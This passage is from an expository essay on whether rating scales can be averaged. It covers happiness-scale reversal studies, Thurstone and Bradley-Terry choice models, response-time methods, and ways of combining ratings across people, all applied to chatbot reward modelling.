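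Ranking two groups without assuming any distribution requires a strict condition, which Bond and Lang's 2018 empirical appendix gives for three categories. The happier group must have nobody in the lowest category, the other must have nobody in the highest, and the happier group's share in the highest must be at least as large as the other's share in the middle. The last part is needed because the happier group's middle answers might all lie near the bottom of that category's range and the other group's near the top. None of the data they examined satisfied the condition. Malaysia was the only country with an unused category, as none of its 1,300 respondents said they were "not at all happy".

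Bond and Lang applied their method to nine prominent research areas. Six appear below, and the other three are the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness.

| Research area | Result with normal distributions | Result with lognormal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| National income in the United States (the Easterlin paradox) | Average happiness falls slightly as income per head rises | It rises with a left skew of c above 0.68 |
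| Age | Happiness is U-shaped over life in most of 12 European countries | Denmark's curve rises steadily with a right skew and falls steadily with a left skew |
| Unemployment and inflation | A point of unemployment is as bad as 1.73 points of inflation | The two are equally bad with a right skew of c = 0.375 |
| Countries | Mexico is happiest | Nigeria is happiest with a strong right skew and least happy with a strong left skew |
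| Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment with housing vouchers | Families offered a voucher for a low-poverty area are happier than those offered none | Families offered none are happier with a right skew of c above 1.33 |
| Women and men in the United States | Women have become less happy relative to men | They have become happier relative to men with a left skew of c at or above 3.9 |

These reversals are not equally believable. At c = 2.10, American happiness in an average year would be about as skewed as American incomes, so the Easterlin paradox reverses at a fairly modest skew. The new positive relation becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only at c = 2.25. The result for women needs a much stranger distribution. At c = 3.9, everyone who is "very happy" lies between −0.02 and 0, while 5 per cent of people lie below −250. Bond and Lang concede that this distribution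 is fairly skewed but reply that it fits the data as well as the normal distribution does.

They regard the choice between such scales as arbitrary because they take happiness to be ordinal. They compare measuring happiness to measuring height without being able to agree on whether to use centimetres or the logarithm of centimetres. They say the argument also works if happiness has a true interval scale that nobody knows. But then only one scale is right, so evidence about how people use the categories could count against an extreme transformation. The amount of distortion needed to reverse the comparison would then matter more than whether a reversal is possible.

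Researchers can also avoid averages by comparing the shares of people in each category, which Bond and Lang accept if the categories themselves are what matters for policy. Similarly, a developer who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers can count the 1s without deciding how much worse a 1 is than a 2.

### Kaiser and Vendrik's reply

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, treat the intensity of happiness as a quantity. They argue that a result can be reversed only if a change makes people happier in one part of the scale and less happy in another, and that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way.

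Their main example is the Easterlin paradox. As American income per head rose, fewer people said they were "very happy", but fewer also said they were "not too happy". For each unit of log income, the first share fell by 0.054 and the second by 0.025. The change in average happiness is therefore

0.025 × (lower gap) − 0.054 × (upper gap),

where the lower gap separates "not too happy" from "pretty happy" and the upper gap separates "pretty happy" from "very happy". With equal gaps the result is negative. It reaches zero when the lower gap is 2.11 times the upper one, and is positive beyond that. Chatbots A and B differ in the same way, since B has more ratings at both ends.

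However, the positive relation never becomes statistically significant, even if the upper gap shrinks to nothing. The original negative relation is not significant either, but it becomes significant if the upper gap is about 3.4 times the lower one. So no respacing of the three categories gives clear evidence that growth has made Americans happier. Bond and Lang obtain a significant reversal because their model also lets happiness change within each category as income rises. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that require such changes highly speculative, because the survey answers don't directly measure differences within a category.

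They also suggest treating a possible reversal as a sign that the analysis has left something out. If growth helps some people and harms others, a researcher can look for variables that explain the difference instead of reporting a single average effect.

The reply works less well for scales with very few categories. Kaiser and Vendrik accept that a ratio of 2.11 may be intuitively plausible, and they say that people seem to space the options less equally when there are only three. In long-running German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they tested.

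### How unevenly people space the categories

Whether a reversal is plausible depends on how people use a scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unevenly a scale is spaced with a number C. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring categories, divided by the largest standard deviation possible for a scale of the same total length. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. For the values 0, 4, 7, 8 and 9 in the chatbot example, C is 0.33.

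In April 2026 they asked 1,127 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then saw a line with a marker for each rating, and moved the markers so that the spacing matched how they had understood the scale when answering. The end markers were fixed and the others started in random positions. To check that people understood the task, the researchers first had them copy an uneven arrangement of markers.

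Kaiser and Lepinteur found an average C of 0.174 after excluding people who failed the checks and correcting for those who didn't make the effort to move the markers far enough. Other ways of handling the data gave averages between about 0.15 and 0.20. Around 36 per cent of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and roughly another third had a C below 0.2. Values above 0.5 were rare. Age, income and other characteristics explained very little of the variation in C.

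Random marker positions would have produced an average C of about 0.3, so 0.174 is closer to equal spacing than chance would produce, but not negligible. People may also have drawn the spacing they thought they should have used, so Kaiser and Lepinteur tried other methods. When they compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, as Oswald had done, C was about 0.14. The same method gave 0.17 and 0.24 for weight in two surveys. In another test, they told some people to treat the life-satisfaction scale as evenly spaced and compared their answers with those of people who had not been told this. That comparison gave a C of 0.12. All the methods ruled out perfectly equal spacing, and none suggested extreme distortion.

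Kaiser and Lepinteur also address the worry that each category covers a range of feelings. When they measured life satisfaction both in categories and on a continuous scale, the results were nearly identical. They mention another approach, in which the economists Liu and Netzer use response times. People tend to answer faster when their feeling is far from a cut-point, so response times give some information about where people lie within a category.

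For any comparison, Kaiser and Lepinteur can calculate the smallest C that would produce a tie. Let β be the difference with equal steps of 1, K the number of categories, and V the variance of the amounts by which one side leads the other above each gap. Then

smallest C = |β| / ((K − 1)·√((K − 2)·V)),

provided that the gaps this implies are all positive. For the chatbots, β is 1 and K is 5. B's leads above the four gaps are −1, −1, 2 and 1, so V is 1.6875 and the smallest C is 1/9, or about 0.11. This is the spacing of 8, 8, 5 and 6 that produced a tie earlier.

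If the rater spaces a five-point form about as unevenly as the average person in the experiment spaced the 0-to-10 scale, her spacing could easily reverse B's victory, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. C measures how uneven the gaps are but not which ones are wide, and wide gaps at the top would increase B's lead. A reversal is impossible when the same side has a large lead above every gap, and easier when the lead changes sides from one gap to another.

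### Signs and relative sizes in published research

Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how much published research depends on assuming that ratings are equally spaced. They reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and 23,104 from 16 papers that used rating scales for attitudes such as trust and willingness to take risks. Each coefficient is the difference in average rating that goes with a difference in something else, such as being unemployed rather than employed.

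The arithmetic is the same as with the chatbots. A researcher can split the scale at each gap in turn and estimate how unemployment changes the share of people above the split. The overall coefficient is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the size of its gap. If all the effects have the same sign, changing the sizes of the gaps cannot reverse the coefficient's sign.

The wellbeing papers gave these results. The two rows on significance cover only the estimates that the papers discussed and based their conclusions on.

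| What changes | With any respacing | With a C of about 0.15 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of a coefficient | 60% | 25% |
| A significant result becomes insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| An insignificant result becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The 25 per cent figure overstates the threat to published conclusions, because 81 per cent of the coefficients belong to background variables that the papers did not report. Of the estimates that mattered to the papers' conclusions and were significant at the 5 per cent level, almost none changed sign at plausible levels of C. Estimates from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were also harder to reverse than others.

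About 85 per cent of borderline results, those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, could lose significance at a C of 0.15 to 0.20, while 95 per cent of those with p-values below 0.001 remained significant at the 5 per cent level under any respacing. A chatbot's large and consistent lead over many prompts should therefore be much less vulnerable to respacing than a narrow one, although Kaiser and Lepinteur did not study ratings of chatbots.

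In the five leading economics journals, some respacing could reverse 41 per cent of the wellbeing coefficients, a smaller share than for trust (58 per cent), risk (56 per cent) or political preferences (44 per cent).

The relative sizes of effects were much less stable than their signs. This matters when a total combines a gain on one answer with a loss on another, because the result depends on which is larger. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effects of unemployment and income in nine studies that included both. They left out four regressions in which some respacing could reverse the effect of income, then divided the effect of unemployment by the effect of a one-unit rise in log income. Plausible respacings moved the average ratio between −2 and −5, and allowing any respacing widened the range to between −1 and −10. On average, unemployment went with lower wellbeing and higher income with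 higher wellbeing, and these signs were fairly robust, but the ratings gave only a rough estimate of how much income would make up for losing a job.

Even a very large sample does not remove this uncertainty. Kaiser and Lepinteur analysed more than 1.2 million answers to an American survey in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. No respacing could reverse the sign of the effect of income or unemployment, but it could change their relative size. With equal steps, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With a C of up to 0.20, the same data are consistent with anything from $186,000 to $312,000.

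## Deriving distances from choices instead of ratings

Someone who only chooses between two answers doesn't have to turn her preference into a number, so it doesn't matter how she would space the categories on a rating scale. But a single choice only shows which answer she prefers, so researchers have to estimate the distance between two answers from how often one is chosen over the other. If A beats B in 99 of 100 comparisons and C beats D in only 55 of 100, the gap between A and B is presumably larger.

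### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He was interested in qualities with no obvious physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on several occasions will sometimes change her answer. Thurstone supposed that each specimen makes a slightly better or worse impression each time, and that she picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. Her answer will therefore change often when the specimens are nearly equal in quality, and hardly ever when they are very unequal.

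If the impressions follow normal curves, the distance between two specimens is

S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the average impressions, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within a comparison. The number x comes from the share of comparisons that specimen 1 wins. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.67 for 75 per cent and 1.28 for 90 per cent, because those shares of a standard normal curve lie below these points.

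Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing on which one observer's impressions form a normal curve, and called it "at best an artificial construct". The normal curve is therefore part of his definition, not something he claimed to have discovered. The definition can still fail, because the same spacing has to produce normal curves for every specimen.

In the simplest version of the law, every specimen has the same σ and r is zero, so the winning share alone gives the distance. Earlier scales for handwriting and children's drawings similarly assumed that differences people notice equally often are equal. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that this assumption fails when some specimens are harder to judge than others. Suppose the impressions of specimens A, B and C have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4.5, and that B is 2 units better than A and C is 3 units better than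 B. With r at zero, the formula gives B a 71 per cent share against A and C the same share against B, although the second gap is one and a half times the first. Chatbot answers probably differ in this way too, since a reader's opinion of a poem is likely to vary more than her opinion of an arithmetic answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a similar one called the logistic. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each answer has a positive weight π, and people choose A over B with probability

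P = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

An answer with a weight of 3 therefore beats one with a weight of 1 in 75 per cent of comparisons. The score s that a reward model outputs is the natural logarithm of the weight, so the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the choice:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s_A − s_B.

| Share choosing the better answer | Odds | Log-odds distance | Distance on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
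| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

In log-odds, the step from 75 to 90 per cent equals the step from 50 to 75 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by 3. The step from 90 to 99 per cent is 2.40, more than the 2.20 between 50 and 90 per cent.

The normal curve gives different proportions. The two columns have different units, so only ratios can be compared between them. On the logistic curve, a gap that produces 99 per cent agreement is 4.2 times as large as one that produces 75 per cent, while on the normal curve it is 3.4 times as large. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* attributes the usual preference for the logistic curve to its heavier tails, which fit real data better, and to its easier computation.

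Checking which curve is right takes a lot of data. If A beats B in 90 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 90 per cent, A should beat C in 98.8 per cent on the logistic curve and in 99.5 per cent on the normal one. A researcher who could compare only these three answers would need more than a thousand comparisons of A with C to tell the two predictions apart reliably.

### What sets the unit

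Scores derived from choices have an arbitrary zero, but their unit is the amount of noise in the judgement. If the gap in liking is d and the noise has size n, the log-odds distance is d/n. Suppose one reader chooses the better answer 75 per cent of the time. A second reader with the same gap in liking but half as much noise will have a score gap twice as large, and will choose the better answer 90 per cent of the time.

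*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology to describe where this noise might come from. In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects noisy evidence about two options until the running total reaches b in favour of one or −b in favour of the other. The total moves at an average speed v, which is the difference in utility between the options. The log-odds of choosing the better option are then 2·b·v, so the model predicts the same choices as Bradley-Terry with a score gap of 2·b·v. If a rater becomes more careful and doubles b, all her score gaps double, even though her utilities haven't changed.

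The scores can form an interval scale of liking only if the noise is the same for every pair. Otherwise, a one-unit difference in score represents different differences in liking for different pairs.

### Testing the model on paintings and faces

The Bradley-Terry model makes the testable prediction that log-odds distances add up. The distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the odds must multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1, or in 90 per cent of comparisons. If A beats C in only 80 per cent, no set of scores fits all three results exactly.

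In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) tested this with 20 abstract paintings by four little-known artists. They recruited 145 people online, showed each person all 190 pairs and asked which painting they liked better. They excluded one person who seemed to choose at random and pooled the choices of the other 144, so the share preferring one painting to another describes the group, not one person's repeated judgements.

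One chain of comparisons from their data shows how closely the odds multiplied. A painting by John Wells beat one by Jean Dubuffet by 94 choices to 50, and that Dubuffet beat another Dubuffet by 128 to 16. If the odds multiply, the Wells should beat the second Dubuffet in 135 of 144 choices. It won 137. A chain through another Wells painting predicts 138 for the same pair.

For the full test, Kattner and Gast compared the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives each of the 190 pairs of paintings its own share of choices. The Bradley-Terry model predicts all these shares from 19 score differences, and its predictions differed from the observed shares by about as much as chance variation would produce (p = 0.63). This doesn't prove that the model is exactly right, but 20 paintings form many pairs on which its predictions could have failed.

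The model did fail for faces in the second experiment, where 196 people chose between photographs of ten young women and ten young men. The shares departed from the model by more than chance would explain (p = 0.003). A simpler check would have missed this difference between the two experiments. The model requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's share against C is higher than both A's share against B and B's share against C. This failed in about 18 per cent of the sets of three for both paintings and faces, because random variation alone produces many such violations.

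The faces did fit a model called elimination by aspects when it included gender. In this model, people ignore whatever two options have in common. Suppose two women's faces have weights of 2 and 1 for their own features, plus 3 for an aspect they share, and a man's face has a weight of 4. The odds that people choose the first woman over the man are then 5 to 4, and the second woman ties with him at 4 to 4. From these results, Bradley-Terry would predict odds of 5 to 4 between the women, so people would choose the first 56 per cent of the time. Elimination by aspects leaves out the weight they share and predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

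The faces also fitted the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when Kattner and Gast analysed male and female raters separately (p = 0.70 for each). The failure might therefore come from pooling people with different tastes, although smaller groups also make a failure harder to detect.

Similarity also causes problems for other kinds of item. In *Probabilistic Choice Models for Psychological Scaling*, Wickelmaier and Schmid describe an experiment in which 74 people chose the more unpleasant of two sounds, from a set of twelve that included a wasp, a waterfall and a dentist's drill. A model that grouped some of the sounds together fitted the choices significantly better than Bradley-Terry. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Bradley-Terry also fails for similar chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two systems' answers. The votes can't show whether similarity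 itself is responsible or whether voters differ in how they value features that related chatbots share. Circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, do not seem to be the main cause, since models that allow them predicted new votes hardly any better.

### How the scores relate to ratings

Kattner and Gast also had people rate the pictures on a 21-point scale from −10 ("totally dislike") to 10 ("totally like"). This lets us compare distances from choices with distances from ratings.

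Kattner and Gast treated the weight π as the amount of liking. The most popular painting had 16.58 times the weight of the least popular one, so they suggested that people liked it more than 16 times as much. In terms of choices, the ratio means only that about 94 per cent of people would pick the most popular painting over the least popular one. Average ratings rose with the logarithm of π, so equal steps in rating corresponded to equal ratios of π. They concluded that the ratings are valid only as an ordinal scale unless researchers transform them.

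But the logarithm of π is the score s that a reward model outputs. Plotted against s, the average ratings lay close to a straight line, which explained 89 to 98 per cent of their variation across the two experiments. From the least to the most popular painting, s rose by 2.81 and the average rating given before the choices rose from −3.13 to 3.40. A 3-to-1 preference therefore corresponded to about two and a half points on the rating scale, wherever the two paintings were on the line.

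So the same data make ratings look either badly distorted or nearly linear, depending on whether π or s measures liking. This is the same ambiguity between e^φ and φ that the axioms for comparing gaps left unresolved, and data on choices don't resolve it either. If s is the right scale, the result supports averaging ratings, at least across people. It is weaker evidence about individuals' ratings, because their distortions may cancel out in an average. The average ratings also stayed between about −3 and 6, so the experiments did not test the ends of the scale, where people tend to use categories unevenly.

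### Telling things apart and caring about the difference

The main objection to distances derived from choices is that people can easily notice a difference that hardly matters to them. Suppose readers compare two copies of a letter, one missing a comma, and 99 per cent choose the correct copy. They also compare two answers about a medicine, one recommending ten times the safe dose, and 99 per cent choose the safe one. Both gaps are 4.60 in log-odds because nearly everyone spotted both mistakes, even though most of these readers would say that the overdose is far worse than the missing comma.

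The order can even reverse if the dangerous mistake is hard to notice. Suppose another answer omits an interaction between two drugs, and only 60 per cent of readers choose the version that mentions it, which gives a gap of 0.41. Adding up these scores would then give more credit for restoring one comma than for correcting eleven such omissions.

Thurstone's full formula helps explain the problem with the comma. Two copies of one letter are almost identical, so whatever makes a reader like one more on a given day makes her like the other more too. The correlation r is then close to 1, which leaves little noise in the comparison. If each copy has a standard deviation of 1 and r is 0.99, a 99 per cent share implies a distance of only 0.33. For two unrelated texts, with r at 0, the same share implies a distance of 3.29, ten times as much.

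The Bradley-Terry model has no term for this correlation, so it treats both cases alike. Such a term is hard to add because, as Thurstone pointed out, if every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed shares. He thought it safe to set the correlation to zero for complex specimens such as handwriting samples, but he was not considering near-copies.

Large gaps are also hard to measure. If raters press the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, no answer can win much more than 99 per cent of comparisons, however much better it is. Gaps far above 4.60 then all look the same, and how bad a disastrous answer appears depends on how often raters press the wrong button.

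Ease of choice and strength of liking may still be correlated when the items are of the same kind. The linear relationship between ratings and scores suggests that they were for paintings and faces. But Kattner and Gast had selected paintings of similar complexity, so no pair differed only in a trivial and obvious detail. Chatbot answers vary much more. To find out how much a difference matters, a developer has to ask raters more directly, for example by having them grade the size of the difference or say what they would pay for the better answer.

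### Pairs that people judge only once

Even if ease of choice were the right thing to measure, developers rarely collect enough choices to measure it for each pair. Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, wrote that his law ideally applies when one observer judges each pair several hundred times. In a typical dataset for reward models, people compare each answer with only one other, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts this with chatbot arenas, where each system is compared many times, and notes that reward-model datasets contain far fewer comparisons than the theoretical minimum for estimating a separate score for each answer.

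A single choice is not enough to calculate a distance, because it doesn't show how often each answer would win. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that choice alone would put the winner infinitely far ahead, since a larger gap always makes the observed choice more probable. Reward models produce finite gaps because they give similar scores to similar answers, so the gap for one pair also depends on choices in similar pairs. If answers with a certain feature beat otherwise similar answers without it 75 per cent of the time, the reward model should learn a gap of about 1.10 for that feature.

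These distances therefore depend on which pairs the reward model treats as alike. Suppose half the pairs contain an obvious mistake, which 99 per cent of raters reject, and half contain a subtle one, which 60 per cent reject. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds, it will fit the overall rejection rate of about 80 per cent and assign both a gap of about 1.4 in log-odds, although the true gaps are 4.60 and 0.41. The assumed curve also matters more here, because the developer has no repeated judgements to check it against.

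Isolated pairs also can't show whether the Bradley-Terry model fails, because checking whether distances add up requires comparing A with B, B with C and A with C. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test and finds that it requires roughly the same conditions as estimating the scores. So a developer with enough comparisons among the same answers to estimate their scores directly can also test the model.

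Developers may not notice that distances are wrong, because they usually check whether a reward model picks the right winner. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes this as a mismatch between what developers train the reward model to do and what they want from the chatbot. Cubing every score would leave every predicted winner the same, but it could change which chatbot has the higher average score over many answers.

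### Response times as evidence about distance

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a researcher who records how long a choice takes gets some information about distance even from a single judgement. In the drift-diffusion model, the average time is proportional to tanh(bv)/v, which falls as the difference in utility v grows. If a gap that produces 75 per cent agreement takes 10 seconds to judge, a gap that produces 90 per cent takes 8 seconds, and one that produces 99 per cent takes 4.7. At 99.99 per cent, it takes 2.4 seconds. Telling 99 from 99.99 per cent by counting choices would take hundreds of judgements, but the difference in time is large. (These times leave out reading and moving the mouse.)

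Choices and response times together give a measure of the gap. If choosing the first answer counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/b. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this linear relation to help a reward model adapt to people whose preferences it was not trained on. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate the average utility gap across a group of anonymous people, even if each makes only one choice. Their method worked on simulated data and on real choices between amounts of money at different dates, but it assumes that everyone has the same threshold b. They note that standard datasets for training chatbots do not yet record response times.

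Response times also depend on how easy a decision is, so they do not resolve the objection about importance. Readers who spot a missing comma at once will choose quickly, which makes the gap between the options look large.

#### Survey answers

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) tested whether people also answer survey questions faster when their feelings are far from a cut-point. They recruited 8,007 Americans online and asked them seven questions on subjects such as happiness, job satisfaction, trust and willingness to take risks. Some respondents had two options, such as "rather happy" and "rather unhappy", and others also had a neutral option. Respondents refined their answers in a follow-up question, for instance to "very happy" or "moderately happy".

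In all 28 comparisons, people who later gave the more extreme answer had answered the first question faster, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1 per cent level. Liu and Netzer had divided each response time by the time the same person took to state their marital status, to correct for differences in reading speed. Without this correction, only 7 of the 28 differences were significant. Among answers by the same person, the more extreme ones were about 10 per cent faster, so a single response time is weak evidence.

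Large groups can still provide useful evidence. Suppose at every moment after the question appears, a larger share of group A than of group B has already answered "rather happy", and a smaller share "rather unhappy". If response speed depends on distance from the cut-point in the same way for everyone, group A must be happier on average, whatever the shapes of the two happiness distributions. This condition is much easier to meet than the one Bond and Lang derived for answers without response times.

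The method ranked groups with high confidence in every comparison for job satisfaction, social life and attitudes to risk. Results were mixed for overall happiness, trust and politics, and the method often failed for patience. It never worked with three options, because people in the middle category get closer to one cut-point as they move away from the other, which makes their response times uninformative. Liu and Netzer suggest that two options with response times may be better than a longer scale. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the theory to other hidden quantities, including the strength of a preference.

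#### Reward models

Response times are harder to interpret when people judge chatbot answers, because long texts take longer to read and some annotators are slower than others. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore rank response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator, and ignore the size of the differences between times.

Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher in each pair, with larger gaps between the scores for faster choices. In the loss function, the probability that a comparison with gap g ranks first is a fraction with e^g as its numerator. The denominator is the sum of e^g for all the comparisons in the group, plus 1 for an anchor whose gap is fixed at zero. The calculation then repeats for the remaining comparisons.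 With a single comparison, the probability is e^g/(e^g + 1), which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

This gives the reward model information about which gaps are larger, as graded comparisons do. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Suppes and Winet's theorem to argue that, under reasonable assumptions, ordering the gaps by size is enough to construct an interval scale.

On simulated raters, for whom the true gaps were known, ResponseRank recovered the sizes of the gaps better than Bradley-Terry did, and needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match its performance. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. The annotators had also graded the strength of their preferences and written justifications, which probably obscured how long each choice took.

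Two other signals in MultiPref did better. Kaufmann and colleagues first ordered the comparisons by whether the annotator had called the preference "slight" or "clear". The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, was then 0.6 percentage points higher than with Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant. When they ordered the comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, accuracy was 3.0 points higher than with Bradley-Terry. Agreement restores some of the repeated judgements that Thurstone's method needs, but it costs four times as much as a single label. Like Thurstone's method, it also doesn't measure how much a difference matters, because annotators can agree as easily about a trivial difference, such as a comma, as about a serious one, such as advice on an overdose.

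RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model prefers the right answers, so the gain does not show that the distances between scores became more accurate. Nobody knows the true distances for real chatbot answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues could calculate their measure of distance exactly only for simulated raters. They also used the resulting rewards to train simulated robots and a driving program. Performance generally improved, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues leave training a chatbot to future work.

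## Adding ratings from different people

ResponseRank never compares one annotator's response times with another's. A developer who adds up ratings has no such option, because the sum sets one person's steps on the scale against another's. Suppose two people grade many chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Rater 1 uses the whole scale, while rater 2 uses only 3 and 4. They grade answers X and Y like this:

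| | X | Y | Range of the rater's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | |

X wins 8 to 7. But rater 2 gave Y his highest grade and X his lowest, while rater 1's preference for X covers only half her range. If we divide each rater's difference between X and Y by that rater's range, rater 1 favours X by 2/4 and rater 2 favours Y by 1/1, so Y wins by 0.5.

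We can't tell from the grades alone which result is right. Rater 2 may find all the answers much alike, with one step in his grades representing the same difference in liking as one step in hers. Or he may feel as strongly as she does but be reluctant to give extreme grades, so that one of his steps represents as much as four of hers. He would give the same grades in both cases. If one of his steps equals w of hers, X leads by 2 − w, so Y wins whenever w is more than 2.

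Collecting more grades would not determine w, because grades contain no information about how one rater's unit compares with the other's. Adding the grades requires either more facts about the raters or a decision about how much weight to give each one.

### Whether people share a unit

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. People compare satisfactions all the time, but he regarded these comparisons as value judgements, not scientific findings. According to *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018), economics courses still typically treat the question of which of two people would value a good more as meaningless. Yet economists who study taxation or climate policy routinely add up people's utilities. If Robbins was right, a developer may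 still choose a value for w, but the choice is an ethical one.

John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if each person's choices between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's choices do too, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. This is a strong argument for adding utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply all of rater 2's utilities by 4 and divide his weight by 4, every social choice stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody has chosen the units of each person's utility.

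One approach that follows Harsanyi uses an impartial observer with her own preferences, who may judge, for instance, that a rich person can give up $100 more easily than a poor one. A developer who picks a rule for combining ratings is in much the same position as this observer.

### Counting just-noticeable differences

Francis Edgeworth proposed a common unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Such an increment, or just-noticeable difference, is the smallest improvement that a person detects with some fixed probability, typically 75 per cent. Argenziano and Gilboa derive Edgeworth's rule from assumptions about choices, without asking anyone how strongly they feel.

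They start from an example of Duncan Luce's. A coffee drinker cannot tell a cup without sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two, and so on for every further grain, but she certainly notices a spoonful. To describe her, they say that she prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ. This gives more than an order. If x is between four and five thresholds better than y, then any other function that fits her choices with the same δ must also put x between four and five thresholds above y. (Within a single threshold the function can still bend freely, so the scale is only almost unique.)

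To combine people, Argenziano and Gilboa assume a condition they call Consistency. When two options differ for only one person, society prefers one of them if and only if that person does. It is hard to object to society following the preference of the only person affected. The condition also requires society to ignore any change that this person cannot notice. One just-noticeable difference for anybody then counts as exactly one for society, so moving one person up a step and another down a step leaves the total unchanged. For options that lie whole numbers of steps apart, society's utility must be

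c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)·uᵢ,

where c is a constant, δᵢ is person i's threshold and δ₀ is society's. People with finer thresholds get larger weights.

The rule fits some common moral opinions. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the car park and the door, so she should get the nearest space. A starving person notices the first dollar of daily spending, while someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one more.

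It fits others badly. If a connoisseur and someone who can't taste the difference must divide a fine wine and a poor one, the rule gives the connoisseur the fine wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the other person could learn to taste the difference, so society may gain more noticeable differences over a lifetime by letting him start now. This reply works only if people can learn. A copy editor might reliably choose between versions of a letter that differ by one comma, and so have many steps between a careless letter and a perfect one, without caring much about any of them. The rule would give her more influence than a reader who notices only large faults but cares about them deeply. This is the same problem as the missing comma, but between people instead of pairs of answers.

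Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency already contains a comparison between people, which they summarise as "one person, one jnd". They prefer Consistency to an earlier derivation by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which society approves of taking a cent from someone who will not notice to give it to someone who will. Consistency does not directly cover that case, because it applies only when nobody else is affected at all.

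A developer could apply the rule by showing each rater the same pairs repeatedly to find the difference that rater detects three times out of four, which is the rater's just-noticeable difference. If rater 1 preferred X by four of her just-noticeable differences and rater 2 preferred Y by three of his, X would win. Developers rarely collect these repeated choices.

### A shared way of using the scale

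*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) argues that people's raw ratings are probably close to comparable already. Plant combines two ideas. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation cooperate to make themselves understood. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate may still coordinate on an obvious choice, called a focal point. When Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

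Someone who rates her happiness from 0 to 10 has to guess how others will read the scale. Plant suggests that the obvious guess is equal steps between realistic limits, so that 10 means about as happy as anyone gets. A private rule, such as making the steps wider near the ends, would defeat her purpose because no reader could know about it. He claims only that people pick up this convention along with the rest of their language, not that they think it through.

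If Plant is right, rater 2's narrow range reflects only that rater's opinion of the answers, and X deserves its win. Plant's argument doesn't require everyone to follow the convention exactly. Random differences in how people use the scale should cancel out in a large enough group, though not with two or three raters, and only if scale use is unrelated to what people like. A difference shared by a whole group would not cancel out.

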